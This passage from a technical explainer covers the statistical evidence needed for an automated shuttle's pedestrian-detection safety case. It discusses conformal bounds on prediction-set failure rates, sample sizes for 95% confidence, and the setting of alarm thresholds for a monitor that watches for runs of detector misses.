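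The last factor in the budget is hard to verify in service because it applies only when both the sets and the emergency brake have failed, which happens twice in a million hours. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle runs out of distance in at most 5% of these cases, the engineers need to observe 59 of them without a hazard, which would take about 30 million hours. Testing the complete shuttle for 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour would take about as long.

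Splitting the rate into factors therefore saves testing only if the engineers can create the rare conditions on purpose. They can disable the detector on a test track, stage pedestrians, or, as Salay and colleagues suggest, insert misses into simulated drives and count the crashes. Each method avoids the wait for rare events but requires an assumption, for instance that artificial misses last as long and occur in the same places as real ones. The chances of error also add up, so four factors with separate 95% limits give only 80% confidence in their product.

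### Uses for a bound of 5% or 1%

At these rates, conformal bounds cannot prove the whole hazard rate, but they can show that the prediction sets meet their part of the budget, which is a failure rate of at most 5% in crossings with a pedestrian in the shuttle's path. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineers need 59 such crossings if they use the largest score as the threshold. A safety case can state the 5% limit as a requirement on a single barrier and leave the rest of the reduction to other barriers with their own evidence.

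The same method can set the threshold of a monitor, a program that checks the detector for signs of failure and slows the shuttle when it finds them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a monitor for a camera-based detector and uses Salay and colleagues' figures of nine misses to lose the track and five more to cause a crash. The paper treats a missed car as hazardous only if the car is inside a region of interest in the image.

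The engineers could collect 299 independent runs of misses long enough to be dangerous, and set the alarm threshold so that the shuttle's monitor would have flagged all of them. With 95% confidence, the monitor then fails to flag at most 1% of such runs. If every alarm comes early enough for the shuttle to stop safely, the monitor reduces the rate of hazards from long runs of misses by a factor of at least 100. A factor of 1,000 would take 2,995 runs. As with Luo and colleagues' driver-warning system, the collected runs must resemble those in service, and a strict target may cause so many false alarms that the shuttle seldom reaches full speed.
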